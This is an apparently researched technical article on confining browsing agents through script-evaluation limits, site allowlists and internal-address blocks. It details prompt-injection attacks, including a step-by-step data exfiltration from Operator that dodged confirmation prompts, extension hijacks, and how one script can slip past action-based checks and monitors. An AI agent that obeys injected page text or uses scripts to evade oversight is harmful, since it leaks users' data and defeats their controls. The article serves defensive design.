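# Limiting what browsing agents may run and where they may go: page scripts, site allowlists and blocked internal addresses

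## How a browsing agent acts and how a web page can turn it against its user

A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts in a browser (clicking, typing, opening addresses) to carry out a user's task. People use these agents to research topics, order groceries, book travel or work through bug reports. The products differ in where the browser runs. Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in early 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a later OpenAI product, the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that users add to their existing browser.

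A browsing agent reads whatever a page contains, and strangers write much of that content. A stranger's text can make the agent follow the stranger's instructions while it still has access to the user's accounts. Developers train models to resist such text, and they can also set limits outside the model that hold even when this training fails. Three such limits restrict the code the agent may run inside a page, the sites it may open, and the network addresses its browser may reach.

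### The agent's loop

A browsing agent works in a loop. The software around the model first records the current page. It can take a screenshot, copy one of two trees that describe the page, or, as agents often do, combine the two. The first tree is the page structure, which the browser builds from the page's code and which contains the headings, links, buttons and text fields. The second is the accessibility tree, a leaner version with the roles and labels that screen readers for blind users need.

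The software passes this record to the model together with the user's request and the history so far. The model returns a tool call, a short structured output that specifies one action from a fixed set, such as clicking element 14, typing certain words or opening an address. An automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer then carries out the action. These libraries control Chromium browsers (Chrome, Edge and others built on the same open-source base) through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the browser's interface for other programs. In other products, a browser extension carries out the action. The page changes, the software records it again, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also takes this cycle as its starting point for confining browsing agents.

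The model only produces text, which other software either acts on in the browser or blocks. This makes it possible to set limits outside the model. The weak spot is the model's input, where the user's words and the page's words arrive in the same stream.

### Addresses, origins and logged-in sessions

Two of the three limits depend on the parts of a web address, so these need some precision.

| Part | Example | Function |
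|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | Sets the protocol; https encrypts the connection, http does not |
| Host | shop.example.com | Names the machine |
| Port | 443 | Picks one numbered entrance on that machine; browsers assume 443 for https and 80 for http |
| Path | /orders/17 | Points to a page or file on the server |
| Query | ?sort=date | Hands extra values to the server |
| Fragment | #top | Marks a place within the page; the browser keeps it to itself |

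The browser sends an address's path and query to the server with the request, so merely opening the address can transmit data that someone has written into them.

The host is a name for people to use. Before connecting, the browser normally looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives a numerical IP address. Most IP addresses lead to public servers, but some, called internal addresses, lead only to the same machine or the private network around it. You can't tell from a name which kind of address it has, so a rule about sites and a rule about network addresses can produce different results for the same request.

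A web page's origin is the combination of its scheme, host and port. Two pages under different paths on shop.example.com share an origin, while a page on blog.example.com has a different one. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script in one origin from reading another origin's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, explain it with a user who has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another. The attacker's script cannot read the bank's page or cookies, even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame (a window within the page).

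The rule binds scripts. It has never bound the person at the keyboard, who may read a balance in one tab and type it into the next, and the agent now sits in that person's place. Once the agent has read a page, the content is part of the model's input, and the same-origin policy does not govern where the model types it afterwards. (In tests of seven browsers with built-in agents, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found several in which a successful attack on the agent could carry data across origins.)

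A browsing agent can do more harm when its user is logged in to websites. When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing a secret identifier. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to that site, and the server treats a request with a valid cookie as the user's own. An agent in that browser therefore acts with the user's authority on any site where the user is logged in. It can read the user's mail or change a delivery address without learning a password, and its requests look much like any others to the server.

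### Prompt injection and how often it succeeds

Prompt injection is text, placed in content the agent reads, that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the user. Language models receive the user's request and the page as one sequence of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. A user who asks the agent to summarize the inbox triggers the attack without seeing it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

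Browsing exposes an agent to attack more than most other work does. Anthropic gives two reasons in an earlier post on its defences: every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry hostile text, and the agent can take many actions that an attacker can misuse.

The most detailed figures for browsing come from the Fable 5.1 card of 1 September 2026. Anthropic built 110 test environments in which the agent always encounters an attack by a professional tester. It ran each environment ten times and used a program to check whether the injection had worked. It ran the full set with the bare model and again in auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode inspects incoming content for injected instructions and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

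| Model | Successful attempts, bare model | Scenarios with at least one success, bare model | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Progress within the year has been fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports attack success rates on an earlier set of 129 environments of 31.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 3.70% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases. When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025,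 new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, as Jeffrey reported in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, called the remaining rate "catastrophic".

The zeros offer some reassurance, and Anthropic also states that every success in the September test fell in a low-severity scenario. But the testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against the newer ones. An attacker who works on the current model may do better. The card's coding tests give an idea of how much the attacker's strength matters. On the same 40 scenarios, one automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts and a stronger one in 56.87%, or 12.80% with the probes for injected text switched on. All the stronger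 attacker's successes came through an older model to which Anthropic reroutes some requests. The same rerouting accounts for 21 of the 29 successes in the browser test. Even a low success rate matters when many agents read the same text. If one attempt in a thousand works, an attack placed in a text that ten thousand agents read will succeed against about ten of them.

Other laboratories have published less about prompt injection. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents in June 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included an injection test only for connectors (the links between a model and outside services such as mail), and Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. The closest available comparison across developers is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and the control of a computer screen but has no separate browser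 test. On this benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. The chance is 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

### A real attack, step by step

In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Operator. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on Rehberger's blog, documents it with screenshots and video. The account under attack was Rehberger's own test account. In its simplest version the attack runs as follows:

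1. The user gives Operator the address of a GitHub issue, a public report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and may add a request to investigate it. Strangers can open issues on most GitHub projects, and the attacker wrote this one.
2. Operator reads the issue and takes the attacker's text for its task. The text contains a link to what looks like a small online tool.
3. Operator clicks the link and thereby opens a page on the attacker's server.
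4. Operator returns to the issue, then opens the account settings on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user has a logged-in session. It copies the user's email address, which other users of the site cannot see.
5. Operator goes back to the attacker's page and enters the email address in a text box. The page sends its content to the attacker's server during typing, so no click on a submit button is necessary.

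The last step is exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place where an attacker can read it. Its odd design exploits a gap in Operator's safeguards. Operator asked the user to watch on some pages, asked for confirmation in the chat before certain actions, and sometimes interrupted the work when a task crossed from one site to another. Rehberger noticed that submitting a form often prompted a question, while typing hardly ever did. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, also pointed out that the protection for explicit submissions did not cover text boxes that needed no submission.

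Variants of the attack worked on other sites, including Booking.com, where Operator leaked the user's address and phone number. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI about three weeks before publication. The demonstrations worked fairly reliably until about a week before publication, when they stopped working. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, and Rehberger expected there were other ways around the safeguards.

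### Which limit would have cut which step

The five steps make it easier to keep the three limits apart, because each limit answers a different question about them.

Script evaluation is a tool that lets the agent write JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and run it in the open page. Banning it would not have stopped this attack, because Operator carried out all five steps by opening pages, reading them, clicking and typing. The attacker's page did use a script to transmit the typed text, but that script belonged to the page, so a limit on the agent's own code would not have affected it. A ban would still block a faster version of the attack. With script evaluation, a single script on the settings page could have read the email address and tried to send it away at once, which might have made the typing in step 5 unnecessary.

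*Which sites may the agent open?* The user's task concerned one GitHub issue, so a navigation allowlist (a list of the sites an agent may open, with all others refused) could have contained only GitHub. This would have stopped Operator from opening the attacker's page in step 3 and the Hacker News settings in step 4, provided that the allowlist applied to links the agent clicked as well as addresses it entered. A blocklist, which names forbidden sites and permits the rest, would probably have failed, because an attacker can register a new host on the day of the attack. However, the allowlist would also have blocked legitimate links from the issue to other sites, such as documentation.

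An allowlist that included GitHub would not have prevented the injection itself either, because the hostile text was on GitHub. In one early test, Rehberger used a GitHub issue to make Operator change the status message on the user's GitHub profile, and Operator did so without asking for confirmation. Rehberger could not repeat this success, but the allowlist would not have interrupted the attack because all of it took place on GitHub.

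A network rule that blocks only internal addresses would not have stopped any of the five steps, because GitHub, Hacker News and the attacker's server all have public addresses. A stricter egress control, meaning a firewall or proxy outside the browser that decides which outgoing connections to let through, could have allowed connections only to GitHub's servers. The connections in steps 3, 4 and 5 would then have failed at the network, even if the browser had allowed the pages to open.

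Blocking internal addresses defends against a different attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a program to send requests to addresses that the program can reach and the attacker cannot. Operator also had possible targets for this attack. Rehberger found web servers running on the same machine as Operator's browser and could find no documentation of their purpose. The post reports no attempt to attack them. An outsider ordinarily cannot contact such servers, but the browser can, and an injected instruction could ask the agent to open their addresses.

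## What an agent gains from running its own JavaScript in a page

An agent that can only click, type and open addresses is limited to the controls a site offers. If it can also run its own JavaScript, it can do most of what the site's own programmers can do to an open page. This adds nothing when the agent only has to read one price, but it can save most of the work of copying a long table, and a few tasks are impossible without it.

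### How the code gets into the page and the result gets out

Playwright MCP is a program that offers the controls of the Playwright library to AI models as tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for connecting models to tools.) Its tool for script evaluation, browser_evaluate, accepts a JavaScript function as text. The simplest example in Playwright's *Code Execution* is a function that returns the title of the page. A call runs as follows:

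1. The model writes the function and returns it as a tool call.
2. The software around the model passes the text to the browser. In Chromium browsers it can use CDP, which has one command for evaluating an expression (Runtime.evaluate) and another for calling a function (Runtime.callFunctionOn).
3. The browser runs the code in an execution context, an environment with its own variables. Each frame of the page has one, and the code runs in the main page's context unless the software selects another.
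4. If the code has to wait for something, such as a reply from a server, the browser can delay its answer until the result is ready.
5. The browser converts the result into JSON, a text format for data, and the software adds it to the model's input.

The last step limits what a script can return. ChromeDriver, a program that testing tools use to control Chrome, sends all its JavaScript through the same command. Chromium's *Run JavaScript Code* warns the project's developers that a result that doesn't fit into JSON can lose information or cause an error. A script can therefore return names, numbers or a whole table, but not a working button. Errors in the code also come back as data, so the model can correct its script and try again.

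### Other code that runs in or around a page

A site's own scripts load with the page and run without a tool call, so menus and forms still work if the agent can no longer run its own JavaScript. Switching off JavaScript in the browser would stop the site's scripts too, which would break many sites.

Chrome normally runs a browser extension's page scripts in an isolated world, where they share the page's elements with the site but keep their own variables. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* gives the example of a page and an extension that each define a variable called greeting without overwriting the other's. An extension can also place code in the main world, where the site's scripts run. Chrome blocks eval(), the JavaScript function that runs text as code, in the isolated world, so an extension cannot run the model's text by passing it to eval() there. It needs another method, such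 as Chrome's debugger interface for extensions, which carries CDP commands.

Agent-written code can also run outside the page. Playwright MCP has a second tool, browser_run_code_unsafe (formerly browser_run_code), that runs code in the Playwright server process, which controls the browser. The code has access to the whole Playwright library. Playwright labels the tool "RCE-equivalent" (RCE is remote code execution, the ability to run code of one's choice on another machine), meaning that the code can do whatever the server process can do.

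Several developers have built their agents around code of this second kind. In the setup that OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, the model writes short programs for Playwright or for PyAutoGUI, a library that operates the mouse and keyboard, and one call can combine several actions with loops and conditions. Cloudflare's *Browser agent* describes a tool that lets the model write JavaScript to issue CDP commands directly. Browser Use, which develops an open-source browsing agent, runs code both outside and inside the page. In an example from its documentation, Python code outside the page calls an evaluate function, which runs JavaScript inside the page to collect product names and prices, and then saves them as a spreadsheet. Such an agent can run scripts in the page even if the model has no separate tool for doing so.

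### What a script can do in the page

Screenshots and the accessibility tree leave out much of a page. A script can read the whole document, including the text of collapsed panels and the exact colour or size the browser has calculated for an element. It can also read the site's variables and the data the site has stored in the browser. However, the content must already be loaded. Many sites load the rows of a long list only when the user scrolls down, so on those sites the script must scroll and wait too.

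Scripts also let an agent wait for a condition it defines itself. Playwright MCP's waiting tool can wait for a piece of text or a set time. The wait command in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, also accepts a JavaScript condition, such as the page's variable "ready" becoming true. OpenClaw's *Browser control API* classes this as arbitrary JavaScript in the page, and the setting that disables the evaluate command also disables these conditions.

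Some controls, such as custom menus and date pickers, do not respond to an automated click. The research agent *Prune4Web* (2025) first tries an ordinary click or keystroke through Playwright. If that fails, its software uses JavaScript to send the page an artificial click event, a fallback intended for sites with complex frameworks such as React and Vue. The fallback does not always work, because browsers mark artificial events and a site can ignore them. The developers wrote this JavaScript in advance and the model supplies only the number of an element, so an agent can get this benefit without being free to write its own scripts.

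A script can also send requests to the site's server without using the page's visible controls. Requests to the same origin carry the user's cookies and therefore the user's authority. An agent could use this to fetch every page of an order history, or to change a setting without clicking through several menus. The script can send requests to other origins, but the browser doesn't let it read the reply unless the other server permits access.

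Willison (2026) gives a clear example of a task that needs a script. The SWE-bench website ranks AI models by the share of programming problems they solve, but in February 2026 its bar charts did not show the percentages. Willison wanted a screenshot that included them, so he asked Claude, through the Claude for Chrome extension, to select the top ten models and label each bar with its value. Claude could select the models by clicking, but it had to write JavaScript for Chart.js, the library behind the chart, to add the labels. An early attempt caused a recursion problem, and Claude then attached a small labelling routine to the existing chart. This put the percentages above the bars, the highest being 76.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

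Clicking could not have done this, because the site had no control for showing the labels. The chart was drawn on a canvas, which has no separate page elements for the bars, and the values were in one of the page's own JavaScript objects. A script in an extension's isolated world could not have accessed that object directly. It is uncertain which software ran the code. The tool call in Willison's screenshot is named browser_evaluate, and in the transcript Claude said it had switched to Playwright, which Willison did not remember configuring. The change affected only the copy of the page in Willison's browser.

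Not every browsing agent can run its own JavaScript. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, its agent mode could not run code in the browser, according to the help page that Willison quoted at the time.

### What the browser denies a page script, and how automation tools change this

The browser applies most of the same rules to an agent's script as to the site's own scripts, but the software that controls the browser is exempt from these rules and can lift some of them for the agent.

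Cookies are the simplest case. A server can mark a cookie as HttpOnly, which means the browser sends it with requests but hides it from scripts in the page. Sites commonly protect login session cookies this way, so a page script can act within the session but cannot copy the cookie. Automation tools can still read these cookies because they get them from the browser itself. A sample listing in Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* includes the value of an HttpOnly session cookie. In Playwright MCP, the cookie tools belong to a storage group that the operator must enable. However, Playwright's tool list places browser_run_code_unsafe outside that group, and this tool gives access to the full library, which includes functions for reading cookies.

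The same-origin policy also applies. Online shops often embed a payment company's card form in a frame, and a script in the shop's page cannot read that frame's content. In a thread on the Grafana community forum, a user of the testing tool k6 ran into this restriction with a payment field and was advised to reach the frame through the automation library. This works because software outside the page can run one script in the shop's context and another in the payment company's, then combine the results. One of Playwright's examples for browser_run_code_unsafe reads a total of $49.99 from such a payment frame.

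A site can set further limits with a content security policy (CSP), a list of rules about the scripts a page may run and the servers it may contact. The effect on an agent's script varies:

- The function itself normally runs in spite of the policy, because it comes through the debugging connection and not from the page. In one of Playwright's own tests, of which GitLink hosts a copy, the policy prevents the addition of a new script element, but the evaluated code that checks for the element's effect runs normally.
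- The policy still applies to what the function does in the page. If the policy bars a server, the function cannot load a library from it or send requests to it.
- Browsers differ over eval(). The protocol definition from Chromium allows it by default in evaluated scripts even where the page's policy forbids it. In Firefox the policy blocked it, according to Mozilla's *script.evaluate and script.callFunction should bypass CSP*, a bug report that asks for the Chromium behaviour.

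Automation libraries can turn off a page's Content Security Policy. Puppeteer has a switch for this, described in *Page.setBypassCSP() method*, which developers should usually set before opening a site because the browser sets up the policy when the page loads. Playwright has a similar option that covers a whole browser session. Playwright's *Configuration* shows that the Playwright MCP configuration file accepts Playwright's session options, so whoever installs the tool can lift the restriction for every page the agent visits.

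Browsers allow certain functions, such as opening a pop-up window, only when the user has just clicked or pressed a key. CDP can also loosen this rule. It lets the software mark a script it runs as user-initiated, and the browser then treats the script as if the user had acted.

### A 500-row table, by clicks and by script

A worked example gives an idea of the savings. Suppose a user wants all 500 rows of a table that a site displays 25 at a time, on 20 pages with a "next" button. The calculation counts tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and rests on these assumptions:

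- A description of one page takes 3,500 tokens, of which 100 are for each row and 1,000 for menus and other surroundings.
- The bare data of a row take 40 tokens.
- Every click returns a description of the new page, as Playwright MCP does by default.
- The model reads the complete history again at each step.
- The script takes 300 tokens. It reads the rows, presses "next", waits for new rows and repeats this until the last page.
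- The count ignores the user's request, the tool instructions and the few tokens of each click.

| | Clicks | One script, rows returned to the model | One script, rows saved to a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| New text from the browser | 70,000 tokens | 23,500 tokens | 3,550 tokens |
| Total input over all steps | 735,000 tokens | 27,300 tokens | 7,350 tokens |
| Text the model writes to deliver the table | 20,000 tokens | 20,300 tokens | 300 tokens |

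In each case, the agent needs one call to look at the first page, then either 19 clicks or one script. Total input differs so much because the history grows by 3,500 tokens with every page, and the model reads the first page 20 times. The last column uses an option of browser_evaluate that writes the result to a file, so the model doesn't have to read or copy the rows. (The calculation allows 50 tokens for the confirmation.) The format also affects token use; Browser Use reports that TSV, plain text with tabs between the columns, took 40% fewer tokens than JSON for its own data.

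Real agents often trim their history, so the 735,000 tokens are closer to an upper limit. An agent that discarded each page after copying its rows would read the 70,000 tokens once, plus its own notes. Even then, long tasks use many tokens. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) reports a successful run on one web task in which the agent discarded old material and still read about 53,500 tokens in each of 41 steps, or about 2.2 million in total.

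The single script works if the site's "next" button replaces the rows within the same page. If the button loads a new page, the browser ends the old execution context and the script stops. The agent then has to run its script again on each of the 20 pages, fetch the other pages in the background, or use automation code outside the page, which keeps running when the page changes.

Using a script also changes which errors are likely. A model that copies 500 rows itself may omit or alter a few. A script copies exactly what it finds, but if it doesn't wait for the new rows to load, it may collect the same page twice. That error may go undetected if the result goes straight to a file. Checking the row count and a few samples takes little effort and would catch most such mistakes.

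An agent can also save calls by grouping actions, without free scripting. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the agent grouped 43 actions into 23 browser calls and finished in 159 seconds. Grouping works well for a form, where the agent knows the next entries in advance, but helps less with the table, where it has to read each page before leaving it. A fixed tool that returned the table's rows in compact form would cut the new text from 70,000 tokens to just over 20,000 without the model writing any code, although it would still need a call for each page.

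### What studies show about the gain

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of in-page JavaScript. A clean test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without browser_evaluate, and change nothing else. The published comparisons change several things at once, and most of the code involved runs outside the page.

The highest figures come from agents that write whole programs. *ActionEngine* (2026) reports 91.2% success on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Compared with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it had 3.2 times lower latency and 8 times lower cost. But ActionEngine also builds a memory of each application's states and the actions that lead from one to the next. This memory allows the program to be short, and the results do not separate its effect from that of writing whole programs.

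Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that clicks are the wrong unit for web tasks. Booking a trip can take tens of interactions, and work across several sites can take more than a hundred. For each one, the agent has to read the page and run the model again. They also give two examples of how an agent can lose the purpose of a task along the way. In one, the user asked for hotels in Anchorage sorted by total distance to a set of museums. The clicking agent entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route, while the agent with code looped over every hotel and museum and added up the distances. Jiang, Xi and colleagues also tested their own system on over a hundred complex tasks, and it completed all of them. That system used typed actions, which are functions with fixed inputs and outputs that developers had prepared for more than ten websites,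 so its success is little evidence about scripts that an agent writes on the spot.

Developers' choices are consistent with these results. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use*, the company trained GPT-5.4 and later models specifically to work with code execution, including work on the page structure. Browser Use's *Code Use* advertises a code-writing mode for bulk jobs such as extracting 1,000 products or the details of 2,000 GitHub users. Browser Use also scored 97% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, and names the addition of Python for parsing pages as the biggest improvement. But it gives no score for the same agent without Python, and it fixed hundreds of special cases in the same period.

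Models also seem to choose code over single actions when they have both. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes web-testing agents that could either take single actions or run scripts. Models with good coding skills chose scripts more often, and the researchers then kept only the script tool in their core set for operating the page. This is weaker evidence for code than a higher success rate would be, since a model may choose code because it saw much of it in training.

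*CoAct-1* (2025) and *OS-Helix* (2026), which also come up often in this debate, combine clicks with code that runs in the operating system. They are relevant to computer use in general but cannot establish how useful it is to run a script inside a page.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier research on tools for web agents often relied on small experiments and settings that were not comparable. They ran a controlled study that varied the tools, models, frameworks and benchmarks, and revised some of the earlier conclusions.

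Agents can also accomplish a lot without page scripts. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tested coding agents with models from five developers, and disabled arbitrary browser JavaScript for all of them but left them a terminal. The agents averaged between 28.1 and 36.5 tool calls per task. Since none of them could run page scripts, these figures are a baseline and do not show how many calls scripts would have saved.

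*WebFovea* (2026) comes closest to showing what fixed tools can achieve. Its agent works from screenshots with a closed set of actions, and its score on a hidden set of tasks rose from 31 to 57 within five days in late August and early September 2026. During that time, the developers added tools for finding and reading text, which cover part of what agents use scripts for. They also made other changes, including retries after failed model calls and a higher step limit. In a small separate test on eight tasks, the agent solved at most one task with a limit of 40 steps and four with a limit of 80, and two of those four needed more than 40 steps. This suggests that scripts could improve success rates as well as costs, because an agent that extracts a table in one call has more steps left for the rest of the task.

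## Why script evaluation is dangerous and how it can be restricted

The argument against script evaluation has three premises: injected text can steer the agent, a script acts with the authority of the page it runs in, and one script can replace dozens of visible steps. If all three hold, an attacker who controls the agent can act through a single script, which a check that inspects clicks, or a user who watches the screen, may miss.

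### How well the argument holds

Injected text can still steer an agent, although much less often than in 2025. Better training alone is unlikely to prevent this. In guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google's Chrome developers say that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model because its behaviour is probabilistic. OpenClaw warns its users that prompt injection can steer the JavaScript its agent runs in a page.

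A script that a browsing agent runs in a page has the same authority as one injected through an older attack, cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, an attacker exploits a flaw in a website's code to run a script in its pages with the authority of whoever is logged in. *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the security company Zenity Labs, describes the script tool in Anthropic's extension as "XSS as-a-service". The attacker no longer needs a flaw in the website, because a misled agent can run the script in any page it has open. The comparison is fair, but the script's authority has limits. The browser still hides HttpOnly cookies from the script and confines it to one origin, and many sites ask for the password again before changing an email address or a payment method.

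Scripts also save steps for an attacker. To share 50 of the user's documents with a stranger by clicking, a hijacked agent has to open each document's sharing menu, type an address and confirm, which takes at least 150 actions. A script can send all 50 requests in a loop with a single tool call. The record of the task then contains a block of code and its result, and whoever wrote the code decides what the result contains, so a script that shared 50 documents could return only the title of the page. Some agents can also group ordinary actions into one call, but a check can still identify each action by name.

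A check tied to particular kinds of action can easily miss scripts. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), a developer's reading of the code of Anthropic's extension, gives an example. The extension verified that the tab still showed the same site before a click, a keystroke, a drag or a form entry. The script tool is missing from that list. The extension also had separate permission types for reading, clicking, typing and navigating, but none for running a script.

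Script evaluation makes it harder for a user watching the agent to spot harmful actions, because a script can send a request in the background without changing anything on the screen. However, user oversight was already a weak protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research in which users did not reliably notice warnings or act on them, and frequent prompts made their behaviour less secure.

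When one script replaces many clicks, a monitor has fewer chances to detect an attack. Suppose it has a 5% chance of recognising each hostile click, independently of the others. An attack of 40 clicks then has a probability of 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%, of escaping detection. To do equally well against an attack that needs only one script, the monitor would need an 87% chance of recognising that script.

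The real difference is probably smaller, because the chances are not independent: a monitor that misjudges one click is likely to misjudge the next. A monitor that reads code may also find more evidence in a script than in a click. It can see in one place that a script collects messages and sends them to an unknown server, but it learns very little from a click on element 14. The argument is therefore strong against checks based on the type of action and reliance on a watching user, but weaker against a monitor that examines the code.

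### What a script adds if clicks can already do harm

An agent that can only click and type can do much of the same damage. The attack on Operator stole an email address that way. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that some agents could read passwords that the page showed as dots. One of these agents, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, did not run scripts of its own. Banning scripts does little to stop an attacker who wants one piece of information that the page displays.

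The ban on script evaluation matters more when the attacker wants a lot of data. An agent that clicks through pages needs several more steps for each additional message or document, while a script needs almost no extra work. A script can also finish before the user has time to press the stop button, and it can read data that the page holds but doesn't display. On some sites, this includes login tokens kept in browser storage that page scripts can read.

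A script can also outlast the tool call that started it by attaching code to the page that runs whenever the user presses a key, until the page closes or reloads. Stopping the agent doesn't remove this code. A script can also change the page's text, so that the user or the agent sees a false balance or a harmless label on a dangerous button. An agent that can only click has no general way to do either.

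### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, both at the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February 2026. They checked whether each agent read content such as embedded frames, other tabs and hidden elements, and what it remembered from earlier chats. They also checked whether it would take actions such as typing on request, obeying text in the page, or running JavaScript that the page did not contain.

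In the test, an outer page stated that Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it added that she liked horses. If the agent's answer mentioned horses, it had read the frame. One success was enough for a "yes". When an agent failed or refused, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in new chats. A "no" therefore means that the agent did not do something in these tests, though it may still be able to.

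| Agent | Read a frame from another origin | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked | Ran its own JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
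| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

Only Claude for Chrome ran injected JavaScript, both in the main page and inside frames from other origins, where it changed the background colour, for example. The same-origin policy still applied to each script, but the extension could choose which frame to put it in. This could let the agent read more of a frame from another origin. Without a script, Claude saw only the visible part, apparently through screenshots. A script inside the frame should also have access to the text further down, but the researchers did not test this.

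They attribute the result to Claude being a browser extension with permission to access content on all sites, whereas browser makers had built the other agents into their own products. In the study's online FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users against Claude for Chrome in particular for this reason.

The extension design is only part of the explanation. Chrome lets an extension run scripts in pages if the user accepts its permissions, but Anthropic chose to give the model this power as a tool, and could have built the extension without it. A browser maker could also add such a tool, and Playwright MCP offers one without being an extension. The Firefox test supports this reading, because the researchers selected Claude there too, but Firefox gave it only a text extract of the page, and it ran no scripts.

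To show the danger, the researchers built a page with an embedded frame from another origin and put instructions for the agent in the frame. Claude asked the user for confirmation, the user answered yes, and Claude then used JavaScript to add the words "Summary Done!" to the outer page. This was not a working prompt injection, since the user had to approve the instructions. It shows what a successful injection could do, but not how often one would succeed.

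The study's only complete data theft did not require a script. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode summarised a page and its embedded frame, then typed the summary into a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. Atlas had no script tool, and Claude, which had one, refused to follow the page's instructions. No agent in the study both had a script tool and obeyed the page.

### What has changed since the tests

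In a follow-up post, also titled *Claude in Chrome*, Zenity Labs reported that a prompt injection hidden in an email made Anthropic's extension run scripts, even in the mode that asks before acting.

Anthropic has since strengthened the product, now called Claude in Chrome. The researchers had tested it in a mode that carried out actions without asking. The current side panel defaults to automatic approval, which works like auto mode. Before each action runs, a classifier (a separate model that sorts inputs into safe and unsafe) compares it with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded against its newer models with these safeguards, in line with the September figures for auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many of the attacks tried to use a script, so the figures describe the safety of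 the whole system rather than of the script tool alone.

Other changes give the agent more freedom. At the time of the study, the extension blocked sensitive sites such as banks. Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Script evaluation still has no listed permission of its own. It is also not among the three actions that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists as needing approval even on a site the user always allows: downloading a file, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations.

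Security researchers have also found ways to command the extension from outside:

- The extension accepted messages from every host under claude.ai. One of these hosts carried a faulty component from another company, through which any website could send Claude instructions as if the user had written them. The security company Koi describes the mistake in Koi's *ShadowPrompt*. A list of exact origins would have kept that host out.
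- Researchers at the security company LayerX found that other extensions could send commands through the claude.ai page, because Claude's extension did not verify who had put the script there. Anthropic released a patch in version 1.0.70, but the researchers maintain that problems remain, as reported by Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*.

Hostile extensions can also hijack agents that browser makers build in. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports such attacks on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as on Claude. An attacker who controls an agent can use its tools, so a script tool makes flaws unrelated to prompt injection more dangerous.

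### Removing the tool, and every other path to it

The most dependable restriction is to give the model no way to run code in the page. Camoufox MCP, a program that lets agents control a Firefox-based browser, keeps script evaluation off unless the operator sets a variable to allow it. Its *Server Policy* labels the setting unsafe because page JavaScript can read the page's state.

Removing script evaluation can require disabling more than one command. In OpenClaw, the wait command also accepts JavaScript conditions, which can do anything a page script can do before they return. If OpenClaw had disabled only the evaluate command, an attacker could still have used an injected instruction to run a script through wait.

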